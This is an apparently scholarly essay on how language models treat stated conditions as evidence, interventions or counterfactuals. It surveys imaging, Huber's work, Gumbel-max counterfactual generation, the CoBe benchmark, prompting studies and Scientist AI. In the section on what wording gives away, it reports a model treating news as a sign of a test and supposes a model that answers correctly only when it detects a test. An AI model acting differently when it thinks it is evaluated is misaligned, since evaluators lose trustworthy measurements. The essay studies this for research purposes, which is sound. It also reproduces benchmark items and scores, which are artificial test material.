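| Causal account | No rise, observed | No rise, imposed | No rise, imposed, knowing there was one |
|---|---|---|---|
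| Pressure causes both; rises restrain inflation | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Pressure causes both; rises do nothing | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Rises push prices up; no common cause | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Surgery gives an exact answer within each row but doesn't determine which row to use. It also assumes that the other mechanisms work as they did before, which is doubtful here. People in the altered economy don't know about the intervention, so when they see the bank ignoring inflation, they treat its inaction as evidence about the bank. This is the inference the user has told the predictor not to make, but when the public makes it, it affects wages and prices. So even within the top row, 0.8 is the right figure for strong pressure without a rate rise only if the public reacts as it did on the rare occasions when the bank chose to hold rates under strong pressure.

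### Nearest worlds

Philosophers had a theory of counterfactuals before there were causal graphs. According to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if the bank had not raised rates, inflation would have persisted" is true if, of the possible worlds where the bank did not raise rates, inflation persists in the one most similar to ours. Stalnaker, unlike Lewis, assumed that there is always exactly one most similar world.

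Lewis also described the matching operation on probabilities, which he called imaging. Conditioning on a statement discards the worlds where it is false, while imaging moves each of those worlds' probability to the nearest world where the statement is true.

In the top row of the table, a predictor that knows about the rise puts 0.9 of its probability on worlds with strong pressure. If the nearest world without a rise has the same pressure and a different decision, imaging gives 0.73. But somebody might judge a world to be more similar to ours if the bank behaves normally in it, which means holding rates only when pressure is weak. All of the probability then moves to weak-pressure worlds, and the answer drops to 0.10. This reading is also possible in English ("if they hadn't raised rates, it would have been because inflation was low"). Imaging therefore depends on a measure of similarity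 between worlds instead of a causal graph, and the user hasn't specified that either.

Franz Huber's *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning* shows how closely the two approaches are related. In a causal model without loops, the background variables determine everything else. An intervention moves the probability of each possible background from the world that background produces under the original rules to the world it produces once the rule for X has changed. This is imaging, with the "nearest" world defined as the one with the same background.

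An intervention is also a kind of conditioning, provided that the predictor assigns some probability to worlds that break the model's rules. The predictor conditions on everything that would be true if an intervention had made X true, which is a stronger proposition than X alone. For example, instead of conditioning on "The bank did not raise rates," it conditions on "Something outside the economy fixed the bank's decision, and everything else followed its usual rules." Ordinary conditioning on the second statement gives the interventional answer.

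That is encouraging for anyone working with predictors, which are built to condition. However, the stronger proposition exists only relative to a causal model. Huber proves that without causal assumptions, learning that X is true is no different from learning that something made it true. A prompt can mention an outside intervention, but the predictor still needs the rules that everything else followed.

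Huber's framework also excludes the interest-rate sentence as it stands. A condition can only assign particular values to variables, and "not raised" means "held or cut". Treating "raised" as a yes-or-no variable gets around this restriction only by hiding the ambiguity, as total cholesterol does.

A companion note tries to do with less. Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, proposes calculating the effect of an intervention by holding the background u fixed and averaging over it:

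P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, u) P(u), summed over all values of u

This requires deciding which variables count as background, but it doesn't require a graph. However, a complete background for 2022 already determines that the bank raised rates, so the probability of no rise given that background is zero and P(y | x, u) is undefined. Huber notes this difficulty and replies that one can always consult the causal model, but then the method needs a causal model after all. A partial background can avoid the zero probability. If u is just inflationary pressure, the formula gives 0.45, the same as surgery, but choosing that variable requires already knowing what the bank responds to.

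### Keeping the past fixed

A simpler rule is to keep everything before the stated event as it was. The Scientist AI design has a rule of this kind, under which interventions may change only beliefs about the future. Such a rule requires dates instead of a causal graph, and documents usually include them. It also rules out the answer of 0.10, because the pressure on prices came before the decision and so has to stay strong.

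For the interest-rate sentence, the rule's result depends heavily on the date chosen. If the past is held fixed until the morning of the March meeting, investors have prepared for a rise that never comes, and much of what happens in the first few weeks is a reaction to that surprise. A user interested in the effects of cheap credit may not want that. Moving the date back to the autumn removes the surprise, but it also stops holding fixed several months of history that the user might have wanted to keep. The bank also met repeatedly in 2022. By the November meeting, the past includes the effects of not having raised rates in March, so the predictor has to impose the condition again at each meeting, against growing pressure to raise rates.

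The rule also doesn't determine which later events should stay fixed. For example, a drought in the summer of 2022 raised food prices and had nothing to do with the bank. Because the drought came after March, a predictor that fixes only the past may replace it with an average summer. Pearl's counterfactuals keep the drought because no arrow leads to it from interest rates. Knowing that the drought should stay requires at least that much of the graph.

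Documents can also appear in a different order from the events they describe. A memoir published in 2024 may be the best evidence of what officials believed in February 2022, so a sensible version of the rule holds earlier events fixed and lets the predictor use later texts as evidence about them. Even then, dates only rule out backward arrows and leave the strength of forward arrows undetermined. Every account in the table respects the order of events, yet their answers range from 0.17 to 0.73.

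### Averaging over causal models

A predictor could instead give each causal account a probability and average their answers. Huber's companion note mentions such a proposal by Reuben Stern (2017), who assigns degrees of certainty to pairs of a causal graph and a probability distribution that fits it. If the predictor gives the three accounts weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the weighted average of the last column is 0.57.

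This always produces a number without requiring a graph from the user. It can also cover the other ambiguities, by assigning separate weights to a bank that misjudged inflation and one that Congress constrained. It corresponds to the second of Spirtes and Scheines's replies. It is probably the best default of these four for someone who asks a predictor a question in ordinary English. But none of the accounts gives the average of 0.57, and a user who is told only that number doesn't learn how much the accounts disagree. The range of 0.17 to 0.73 is at least as informative as the average.

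The weak point of this approach is the choice of weights. Records of rates and inflation cannot shift the weights, since all three accounts predict those records equally well. The weights must come from other parts of the corpus, such as economists' arguments and studies of unexpected rate changes, or from the predictor's inductive biases. The predictor must also choose them without using the stipulated condition. Suppose that one account describes a bank that almost never raises rates. If the predictor uses "the bank did not raise rates" as evidence when it sets the weights, it will favour that account and return to the evidential reading. The way the possibilities are divided also matters. Huber points out that the recommendations of Stern's decision theory depend on which set of possible states the decision maker considers.

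### A language model inside the user's graph

In *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators*, Bynum and Cho (2024) avoid choosing a causal graph by having the user draw one. A language model supplies the probabilities, and they call the result a sequence-driven structural causal model. Each variable is a set of possible sentences, such as "The weather outside is sunny" and "The weather outside is rainy". To generate a value for a variable, the procedure gives the language model only the sentences chosen for that variable's direct causes. It then rescales the model's probabilities for the permitted sentences so that they add up to one, and picks a sentence at random according to those probabilities. To intervene, the user writes in a sentence for one variable and lets the procedure generate the rest.

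In a small demonstration with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, Bynum and Cho showed how completely the user controls the causal structure. They generated 1,000 observations from each of two graphs, whose variables include the weather, whether a runner goes to the gym or runs outside, and whether the runner's marathon time improves. In the first graph, the weather affects both the choice of exercise and the marathon time. In the second, the exercise and the marathon time affect the weather, which is impossible. Both datasets had the statistical pattern that their graph implies. When Bynum and Cho held the weather fixed, the correlation between exercise and marathon time shrank in the first dataset and grew in the second.

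For the interest-rate sentence, a user might draw arrows from inflation in early 2022 to the bank's decision, and from both to inflation in 2023. do(no rise) then has a definite value, though not necessarily a correct one. In the last step, the language model predicts how a text continues after "Inflation was 8 per cent. The central bank did not raise rates." The model treats this text as evidence, as it would any other, and may infer that the country's government controls its central bank, or that the passage is fiction. The graph has no variable for either possibility, so surgery on the graph cannot remove these inferences. Bynum and Cho acknowledge part of this problem, noting that all the variables have a common ancestor in the language model's training data.

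The choice of language model also affects the results. In a larger example with 14 variables about breast cancer patients, Bynum and Cho wrote ten phrasings of each variable, because small changes in wording can alter the answer. They asked how the level of a protein in the tumour affects the probability of one treatment. With the same graph, the average effect was zero when GPT-2 supplied the probabilities, but a higher level always made the treatment more likely when Llama-3-8b did. Bynum and Cho present such comparisons as a way to audit what a model has learned, which is a safer use than forecasting.

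To answer a counterfactual, the procedure keeps the recorded background values and everything that the graph does not place downstream of the intervention, then generates the downstream variables again. This would keep the summer drought, if the user had included it. But it requires a record of the background values, which exists when the procedure generated the data itself but not for the real 2022. And because the downstream variables are new random draws, the inflation that actually followed does not affect the answer.

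### Replaying the randomness

Other methods need no graph from the user because they apply the causal model to the process that generates the text. A language model computes probabilities for the next token, and a sampler uses them to pick one at random. To work out what the model would have written after some change, we have to decide how the sampler's randomness carries over. The usual solution is a mechanism that *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) developed for evaluating decisions. For each possible token, the sampler draws a random number from the Gumbel distribution and adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability. It then picks the token with the highest total. This reproduces the model's probabilities exactly. Since all the randomness is in the drawn numbers, anyone who reuses them can rerun the generation with one thing changed.

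The mechanism favours the original text. Suppose the model gave token A a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4, and the sampler picked A. If a change raises A's probability to 0.7, the rerun will certainly pick A again. The rerun can pick a different token only if that token's probability has risen relative to A's.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, edit a text partway through by changing a token, keeping everything before it, and regenerating the rest with the random numbers saved from the original generation. In 4,000 edited answers from two models, the regenerated text stayed closer to the original than text produced with fresh random numbers. In one of their examples, Captain Lyra finds a legendary island, reaches for its treasure and loses everything. When they changed her name to Maeve in the opening sentence, the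 next sentence stayed the same, but the story soon diverged and Maeve got back her lost love. The new name affected the ending because it slightly changed the model's probabilities for all later tokens, though no reader would think that the captain's name caused the happy ending.

Intervening on a text leaves everything earlier in the text fixed, which may have little to do with what came earlier in the world. Chatzi and colleagues also had the models invent census records that listed each person's attributes in a set order, with education after income. Changing a person's sex could therefore change their income, but changing their education could not, because the income was already on the page. News reports also often put effects before causes. If an article opens with "Mortgage costs doubled last year" and mentions the rate rises in its third paragraph, changing "raised" to "held" there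 leaves the doubled mortgage costs in place. Chatzi and colleagues warn that their counterfactuals may conflict with the causal model of the world that people share.

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, change the model instead of the text. They start from a finished sentence, infer which random numbers could have produced it, and feed those numbers to an altered version of the model. In one test, they used MEMIT, an editing method, to change GPT2-XL's stored location of the Louvre from Paris to Rome. They regenerated 75 sentences that had placed the museum in Paris. Only 54.6 per cent of the new versions placed it in Rome, and the rest still placed it in Paris.

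Other details changed too. A sentence in which one Bernard le Gendre established the Louvre in Paris in 1308 became one in which Pope Hadrian established it in Rome in 1108. Ravfogel and colleagues treat such changes as unwanted, on the grounds that an ideal edit would change only the location. That standard is too strict for a stipulation about the world. If the Louvre were in Rome, a visitor would walk out into different streets, and a good answer should reflect this. But an intervention should leave the founder unchanged, because whoever founded the museum came before its location and helped to determine it. A backtracking reading would replace him with somebody more likely to build in Rome. Separating the proper consequences from the side effects requires a causal model of museums, and the method only has a causal model of the text generator.

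Even for the generator, the answer depends on an assumption about the sampling mechanism. Many mechanisms produce the same token probabilities but different counterfactuals, so the probabilities alone are not enough to move from interventions to counterfactuals in the causal hierarchy. Chatzi and colleagues build the sampler themselves, so they know that it used the Gumbel mechanism to produce their texts. Ravfogel and colleagues assume that mechanism, citing its long use in research on how people choose between options.

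The choice has practical effects. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that these methods always increase the probability of the token that originally appeared. If an article said that the bank raised rates and inflation then "fell", a rerun with "held" in place of "raised" is more likely to produce "fell" than ordinary sampling from the model would be. Some increase is reasonable, because the fall is evidence about conditions at the time, but its size comes from the mathematics of the sampler and has no connection with monetary policy.

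*Gumbel Machine* (2026) extends the approach to text that people wrote. It recovers random numbers from students' writing by treating a language model as a stand-in for whatever process produced the text. For a newspaper article about the rate rises, the recovered numbers would represent everything the language model failed to predict, including facts that the reporter had and the model lacked. Replaying the numbers would hold the reporter's phrasing and these facts fixed together, with no way to vary only the facts that depended on the bank's decision.

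## Wording a query so that the condition is taken as given

The easiest way to get a model to take a condition as given is to word the query so that it stipulates the condition. English has a verb form for this. A user can also name the intervention explicitly, attribute the condition to a speaker, or tell the model to answer as if the year were earlier. Nearly all tests of such wordings use chat assistants, which are predictors trained further to follow instructions. A model with only pre-training would probably respond to the same wordings less reliably.

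### "Did not" and "had not"

Philosophers have compared two sentences about the Kennedy assassination since at least 1970, when Ernest Adams wrote about them. "If Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, someone else did" is an indicative conditional. Almost everybody agrees with it, because somebody shot Kennedy. "If Oswald had not shot Kennedy, Kennedy would have lived" is a subjunctive conditional, and its truth depends on whether a second gunman was waiting. Someone who believes Oswald acted alone can accept both, even though only the second supposes that Kennedy survives.

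Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues, in *CoBe*, a benchmark from Columbia University, express the two as different queries. In words, they are:

Indicative: P(story | Oswald does not shoot, Kennedy dies)

Subjunctive: P(story under do(Oswald does not shoot) | Oswald shoots, nobody else shoots, Kennedy dies)

Answering the indicative query means keeping the death fixed and changing who fired. Answering the subjunctive query means inferring the background from the actual events, including the fact that nobody else was shooting, and letting the death change. If the text leaves open whether there was a second gunman, the subjunctive question has no definite answer. *CausalT5k* (2026), another benchmark, labels such questions "Conditional" and treats a forced yes or no as a failure of counterfactual reasoning.

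After "suppose", the verb can often be read as either indicative or subjunctive, as in "suppose the company recalled the product". "Suppose the company had recalled the product" is clearly subjunctive, but it also suggests that there was no recall. A predictor that makes this inference should give the counterfactual answer, which is 0.026 in the recall example. A user who doesn't know whether there was a recall, and wants the interventional answer of 0.068, would do better to write "if the company were to recall the product". Even a clear subjunctive permits a backtracking answer, in which the recall has its usual causes.

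### How often the subjunctive works

CoBe tests whether models give subjunctive requests the interventional reading. It contains 2,377 scenarios, averaging 38 words, on subjects from medicine to finance. Raghavan and colleagues wrote a core set by hand and discarded any scenario in which it was unclear what caused what. They then used language models to generate variations, which they checked themselves. The model must rewrite each scenario to reflect one change. Three versions of the request ask for "what would have happened instead had", "what happens if" the change "had occurred", and "what would have occurred had". Each model's score is its average over the three versions.

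Many different rewrites can be correct, so every scenario has its own criteria. A rewrite must change every event that depends on the change and no others. Connecting words must also fit the new story, so "due to the heatwave" should become "despite the heatwave" if the server room now stays cool. Some scenarios also require a quantity to move in the right direction, or background that the text only implies to stay fixed. In one, a woman walks east across the Brooklyn Bridge at 8 a.m. with the sun in her face. If she walks at 6 p.m. instead, the sun should be behind her. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 judges each criterion separately, and a rewrite counts as correct only if it meets all of them.

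The three flagship models in the test, all from early 2026, averaged 53.94 per cent.

| Model | Score | Relatively good at | Relatively bad at |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 55.7% | Leaving unaffected events alone | Changing quantities |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.7% | Keeping the grammar coherent | Leaving earlier events alone |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52.4% | Changing quantities | Keeping implied background fixed |

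Five smaller open models scored between 33.6 per cent (Llama3-8B) and 48.5 per cent (Gemma-27B), so the best of them came within four points of Claude. The large models were clearly better at keeping implied background fixed. Models of every size tended to fail by changing events that should have stayed the same, and less often by leaving out a consequence or using the wrong connecting word.

Two of the paper's cases show these errors. In one, Professor Vance has noticed that the sky stays clear whenever he listens to classical music on the drive to his observatory. Last night he drove in silence, and clouds hid a rare comet. When asked what would have happened if he had listened to classical music, Gemini predicted a clear sky and a brilliant view. It treated the music as evidence about the weather, as conditioning does when two things are correlated. This is a reasonable prediction of how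 a fictional story would go, since a writer who mentions such a pattern usually means to use it.

In the other case, a surgeon sees a clear fracture of the left femur on a scan and schedules an operation. The user wants to teach medical staff when to report a colleague, and asks for a version in which the surgeon recommends physiotherapy instead. The fracture should therefore remain, and the staff should be alarmed. In Claude's version, the bone was intact, the patient had inflamed soft tissue, and the staff processed the referral as normal. Claude accepted the condition but inferred a likely cause for it, which made the result useless as a teaching case. It made the same kind of change to a story about a steel alloy that broke because of its high carbon content, lowering the carbon when asked for a version in which the alloy did not break.

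Raghavan and colleagues conclude that the models lack the ability to reason counterfactually, and that misreading the request is not the main problem, because the three phrasings gave almost identical scores. This conclusion is too strong, because all three phrasings are subjunctive, and a model that reads subjunctive requests evidentially would fail on all of them equally. Claude's femur story, for example, is a competent answer to the evidential question. Two more versions of each request would help settle the matter, an indicative one to show how much the grammar contributes and one with an explicit instruction to leave earlier events unchanged. CoBe has neither because its purpose is to test the ordinary language of lay users.

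The scores also depend on a strict judge. Three expert raters assessed 100 rewrites from one of the models, and the judge agreed with their majority on 77. In 21 of the 23 disagreements, the judge rejected a rewrite that the raters had accepted. These figures imply that the raters accepted 67 of the 100 and the judge 48. If the same proportions held for the flagship models, people would accept about 70 per cent of their rewrites. Raghavan and colleagues attribute the gap to raters who missed points of chemistry or grammar. That may be partly right, but some of the criteria are debatable. In one scenario, somebody mentions that parking near a temple fills up early, and the narrator leaves home before sunrise for a morning ceremony. When asked for a version with plenty of parking, GPT-5.4-Pro had the narrator leave after sunrise. This counted as an error, although many readers would think the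 narrator left early because of the parking.

The raters also had written instructions to reject any rewrite that changed events the intervention could not have affected, so their agreement with the judge doesn't show that ordinary people would read the request this way without being told. Even with the instructions, all three agreed on only 65 of the 100 rewrites.

For short scenarios with a fairly obvious causal structure, a subjunctive request got the flagship models of early 2026 to intervene correctly at least half the time. Many of the failures look like acceptance because the answer keeps the condition in place, but it also changes the condition's causes to match.

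### Naming the intervention

A user can avoid grammatical ambiguity by using the technical term "intervention". Kasetty, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating Interventional Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, on models that are now old. They described each arrow of a small causal graph in words ("A causes B") and told the model that these were all the known relationships. They then announced a "perfect intervention" on one variable, written with the do-operator, and asked whether one variable caused a change in another. If the intervention is on B, for instance, A no longer affects B, so the answer to whether A causes a change in B is no. They counted an answer only if the model also got the question right without the intervention.

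With random letters as variable names, GPT-4 was right every time on two of the three kinds of graph. On the third, a chain in which A affects C only through B, it scored between 78 and 96 per cent, depending on the variable. GPT-4o never fell below 87 per cent, while LLaMA-2 scored between 16 and 69 per cent. Kasetty and colleagues also tried variables with well-known causal relationships, to test whether the GPT models would recall the usual relationship and ignore the intervention. Accuracy was much the same overall.

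This framing does get the model to treat a condition as an intervention, but the test removed most of the difficulty because the prompt supplied the causal graph and the model only had to say whether an effect existed. To use the same method for the recall, the user would have to write that a fault causes both recalls and injuries and that recalls do not affect injury reports. Without those statements, the model would have to choose its own graph to interpret "do(recall)".

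Describing the intervention as an event may work better. "A regulator drew products by lottery and ordered their recall" leads to the interventional answer even if the model treats every word as evidence, because the result of a lottery carries no information about the product. This wording expresses Huber's point that an intervention is conditioning on a stronger proposition. Neither CoBe nor Kasetty and colleagues tried it. Shops and customers might ignore a recall they knew was random, so the query may also have to say that the lottery was kept secret from them. No lottery would be believable for an event such as a central bank's decision on interest rates, and an unbelievable one could lead the model to read the text as fiction.

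### Getting a false condition accepted

None of these wordings helps if the model ignores the condition, which is more likely when the condition contradicts what the model learned in training. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, use the question "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" To answer "Italy", a model has to override one fact it has learned and keep using another. (Even this answer assumes a causal graph. France put up the tower for its 1889 world's fair, and if Paris had always been Italian, it would presumably have chosen another city.)

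In their main test, Yamin and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 a premise about what causes what, then asked a yes-or-no question that depended on it. Both models were right at least 90 per cent of the time when the premise agreed with what they already knew. Accuracy fell to between 60 and 75 per cent when the premise was new, such as rain causing a boy called Timmy to eat vegetables. When the premise contradicted what the models knew, such as excessive rain causing deserts to expand, they did little better than chance. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step did not solve the problem. Yamin and colleagues describe two opposite errors, which are ignoring the premise and following it so closely that relevant knowledge is left out.

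An explicit instruction to accept the premises does not fully prevent a model's prior knowledge from affecting its answers. Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, gave 11 models logic problems and told them to use only the stated premises, whether or not these were true. Accuracy averaged 72 per cent when the content agreed with the models' knowledge and 58 per cent when it conflicted, a gap of 14 points. The gap exceeded 30 points on some forms of argument that involve negation, but making the arguments longer had little effect on it. The average gap fell to 7 points when the prompt asked the model first whether the conclusion was believable and then whether it followed from the premises.

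A related tactic is to attribute the condition to somebody. In *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) took passages that answered factual questions and replaced the correct answers with false ones. In one passage, for example, a performer called Bosco headlined the 2017 Super Bowl show instead of Lady Gaga. They used only questions that the model, a version of GPT-3.5, could answer correctly from memory. Of the model's answers that matched either the passage or the original fact, 35.2 per cent gave the original fact. That share fell to 11.0 per cent when the prompt attributed the passage to a narrator ("Bob said") and asked for the answer "in Bob's opinion".

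Worked examples had an even larger effect. When the prompt included up to 16 questions in which the passage was false but the answer followed it, the share fell to 7.0 per cent without any mention of Bob. Combining these examples with the Bob wording and an instruction to read the passage lowered it to 3.0 per cent. Examples with true passages raised it to 53.3 per cent, presumably because they never required the model to choose between the passage and its memory.

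These results show only a weak form of acceptance. "Bob said that the company recalled the product" reports what Bob said, and a model can repeat that without treating the recall as true. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether the models could apply the new fact to further questions. The frame also does not work for interventions, because Bob would reasonably infer from the recall that the product is probably faulty, and so put the probability of injury reports at 0.34.

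Both the Bob wording and the believability question make it easy for the model to work with the condition while treating it as false, or at least as somebody else's claim. Hubinger and colleagues considered the opposite approach for pure predictors, which is to make a prompt indistinguishable from a real observation. For a chat assistant, it may be better to admit that a condition is false.

The alternative is to write as though the condition were common knowledge, as in "Why did the company wait so long to recall the product?" *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, on questions that take a false claim for granted to varying degrees. With strongly worded questions, the models left between 37 and 70 per cent of the false claims unchallenged. The researchers also read 240 responses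 in which two of the models supported a false claim, and found expressions of doubt in the reasoning behind 57 per cent of them. A presupposition can get a model to accept a condition, but the model then treats it as a fact about the real world. It may tell the user that the recall happened, and it has good reason to infer a fault.

A model can also accept the condition at first and depart from it later. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked six recent models 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 64.6 out of 100. Among answers that scored below 60, the share that departed from the premise at some point ranged from 14.5 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 38.8 per cent for Qwen3-Max and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Missing or unsupported causal steps were more common than such departures for every model. Two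 prompting strategies designed for counterfactuals added only 2.6 and 1.4 points to GPT-5.5's score, but Wang and colleagues tried them only on that model, which already kept to the premise best. They did not compare "what if" with "suppose" or "assume", so choosing among those words is still guesswork.

### Answering as if it were 2018

A condition about the past often conflicts with the record of what happened next, and the user may want the model to set that record aside. A prompted knowledge cutoff is an instruction to answer as if the model knew nothing about events after a given date. Forecasters are interested in it because it would let them test a model on events its training data already cover.

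Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested instructions to answer as if from an earlier knowledge cutoff on DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4o. When a question asked directly about something that had changed since the cutoff, such as who was president, the models switched to the older answer about 82.5 per cent of the time. For words with new meanings, such as "TikTok", they did so 70 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 19.2 per cent when the later event affected the answer but wasn't mentioned in the question. For example, a model with a 2018 cutoff should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will be held in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them to 2021 came after the cutoff. The models mostly answered 2021, which depends on the later information they could usually withhold when asked for it directly.

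Reasoning models did much better on these indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, and OpenAI's o3 about 51 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-4o. But telling a model to think before it answers does not always help. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that telling GPT-4o to think step by step cut its success on a filtered set of the same questions from 50.5 to 25.1 per cent. They suspect that the extra steps bring up facts from after the cutoff. The instruction hardly affected the reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, which scored 61.6 per cent without it and 61.2 per cent with it. Perhaps models trained in long reasoning are better at noticing and discarding such facts, though neither paper tests this.

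A short reminder worked better. GPT-4o's success rate rose to 64.6 per cent when it had to restate its cutoff in a sentence before answering, and to 66.4 per cent when it also had to recall relevant facts from before the cutoff, with their dates. Asai and colleagues then asked Llama-3.3-70B whether 900 historical events had ever occurred, with cutoffs up to nine years before each event. Restating the cutoff and recalling earlier facts together raised its success rate from 72 to 89.5 per cent.

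A cutoff limits what the model knows but doesn't specify how it should treat the event the user asks about, so it neither gets a condition accepted nor intervenes on it. It could still be useful combined with another wording. For the interest-rate question, a user might set the cutoff at February 2022 and then ask what happens if the central bank does not raise rates. In the invented example where rate rises restrain inflation, a model that respected the cutoff perfectly would give inflation a 0.17 chance of persisting if it treated the decision not to raise rates as evidence, and 0.45 if it intervened. It could not reach the counterfactual answer of 0.73, which depends on knowing that the bank did raise rates. The cutoff would also exclude the summer drought, which the user may have wanted to keep.

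### What the wording gives away

All these framings add text to the prompt, and that text can itself be evidence. If people wrote "suppose, for the sake of argument, that the company were to recall this product" about 3 per cent of faulty products and 1 per cent of sound ones, because they tend to think about recalls after hearing complaints, the sentence would raise the probability of a fault from 0.10 to 0.25. A predictor could then infer nothing from the recall itself, as stipulated, and still put the probability of injury reports at 0.14, twice the interventional answer. That inference is sound for a stranger who comes across the sentence, but it doesn't help the person who wrote it, who already knows why they asked.

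Asai and colleagues' historical questions have the same feature. If the cutoff comes before a named battle, the correct answer to whether that battle has ever occurred is "no". But people seldom ask about battles that never took place, so the question itself is a reason to say "yes", even for a model that uses no knowledge of anything after the cutoff.

More explicit wording can make the problem worse. Hardly anyone writes "treat this as a perfect intervention and infer nothing about its causes" except in statistics courses and tests of language models, so the instruction gives a predictor strong evidence that it is looking at a prompt, written as an exercise or a test. This inference sometimes helps, because textbook answers to questions about interventions do treat the condition as an intervention, which may partly explain the GPT models' high scores on do-operator prompts. However, textbook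 exercises have tidy numbers and few side effects, so a model that expects one may leave out the messier consequences of a real recall.

It also makes success on a benchmark harder to interpret. Gemini 3 Pro treated accurate news as a sign of a possible test, and a prompt full of causal terminology could easily have the same effect. A model that treats the condition as an intervention only when it classifies the prompt as a test would score well, but would treat the condition as evidence when an official asks an ordinary question about a recall. To detect this, an experimenter would have to put the same stipulation into text that doesn't resemble a test, such as an email between colleagues.

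A user can partly correct for the evidence in the wording by asking the question twice, once with the recall and once without it, in otherwise identical words. If both versions are equally strong evidence of a fault, a predictor that intervenes will give 0.14 each time. Both answers are too high, but their difference is zero, which is the correct effect of a recall on injury reports in this example. The correction is only approximate, because people who ask what would happen with a recall are often worried about different products from those who ask what would happen without one.

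## Separate notation for facts, reports and interventions

Wording has only a small effect on whether a model treats a sentence as a fact or as somebody's claim. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models a short scene, a conclusion about it and one new sentence that made the conclusion more or less likely. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, but less so if there is a water-splashing festival nearby. The new sentence began either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". Across 15 setups, several of them with models from 2026, the new sentence moved the probability of the conclusion in the right direction by an average of 16 to 29 points. In 13 setups the "learned" version moved it further, but only by 2 to 9 points. The data don't show how large this gap should be, and a small one would be right if most of what people say is true. But in seven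 setups the probability also moved in the wrong direction more often with the "someone said" version, which ordinary caution about hearsay would not explain.

An alternative is to mark each condition in the training data as a fact, a report or an intervention, using a separate notation for each. The notation in a query would then show which one the user means.

### Turning text into records

Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI is the most detailed proposal of this kind. It is a predictor that takes a statement, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030", and returns the probability that the statement is true.

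Before training, a step called contextualization would turn every source into records of two kinds. A factual observation is a directly measured value, the output of a program that somebody ran, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named person or organisation said something, along with the source, the place of publication and the date. Most ordinary text becomes a communication act. For example, the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards would become a record that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated this in 2025. The record is true even though the claim is false. Text that makes no claim, such as "Hello!", can also become a true record of who said it.

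This makes repeating a claim much less influential. In *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with text saying that the Earth is flat. An ordinary model trained on that text would come to say the same, whereas a model trained on contextualized records would only learn more about the people who make the claim.

Such records would teach a model who says what, but not what is true. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat the truth of each claim as a latent variable, which the model never observes but can infer. Suppose a record shows that a newspaper reported a recall. A second trained model, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that might explain the record, and these must include "the company recalled the product". The predictor gives that statement a probability, and training adjusts the predictor according to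 how well such statements explain the records. A real recall would also explain a notice on the company's website and a customer's complaint about a refund, while a careless reporter would explain only the newspaper article. Because one fact can explain what many people say, Bengio and colleagues expect the best explanations of the data to rely heavily on facts.

A user could then state a condition in factual notation. The predictor would condition on the recall itself, whereas an ordinary prompt makes it condition on a text reporting the recall. "It's fiction" and "it's a test" explain why a text exists, so they would no longer compete with the recall. The predictor would still infer the recall's likely causes, so factual notation gets it to accept a condition without intervening on that condition.

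The recall example shows how much the notation matters. Suppose the newspaper reports 90 per cent of real recalls and wrongly reports a recall for 2 per cent of products that were not recalled, and that its reports have no other effects.

| Condition | Recall happened | Serious fault | Injury reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newspaper reported a recall | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| The company recalled the product | 1 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
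| do(the newspaper reports a recall) | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.068 |
| do(the company recalls the product) | 1 | 0.10 | 0.068 |

Planting a story in the newspaper doesn't change the product, so every figure in that row is the same as it would be without the story. Contextualization provides notation for the two conditions without do().

### Whether factual notation refers to facts

Outside mathematics and science, nearly all records would be communication acts, so the predictor would rarely see factual notation applied to companies or politics. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer supplies practice with this notation, because it has to propose "x is true" whenever somebody claims x. But nobody tells the predictor whether x is true, and a variable for what well-informed people believe might explain the records better than a variable for the truth. For much of the twentieth century, for example,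 doctors blamed stomach ulcers mainly on stress and diet, although a bacterium causes most of them. A variable for medical opinion would have predicted the textbooks of the time better than a variable for the real cause.

Bengio and colleagues argue that a distorted meaning of this kind would be hard to sustain, because the same variable has to fit paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements, and any departure from the ordinary meaning makes the model more complicated without usually improving the fit. This argument is fairly convincing where measurements are plentiful, but much weaker for something like the private motives of central bank officials, where almost all the evidence is what people said. They present it as an assumption to test in a working system. They suggest testing with minimal pairs, which are queries that differ only in whether a claim appears as a fact or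 as a communication act, and checking that a query gets the same answer after paraphrasing or translation.

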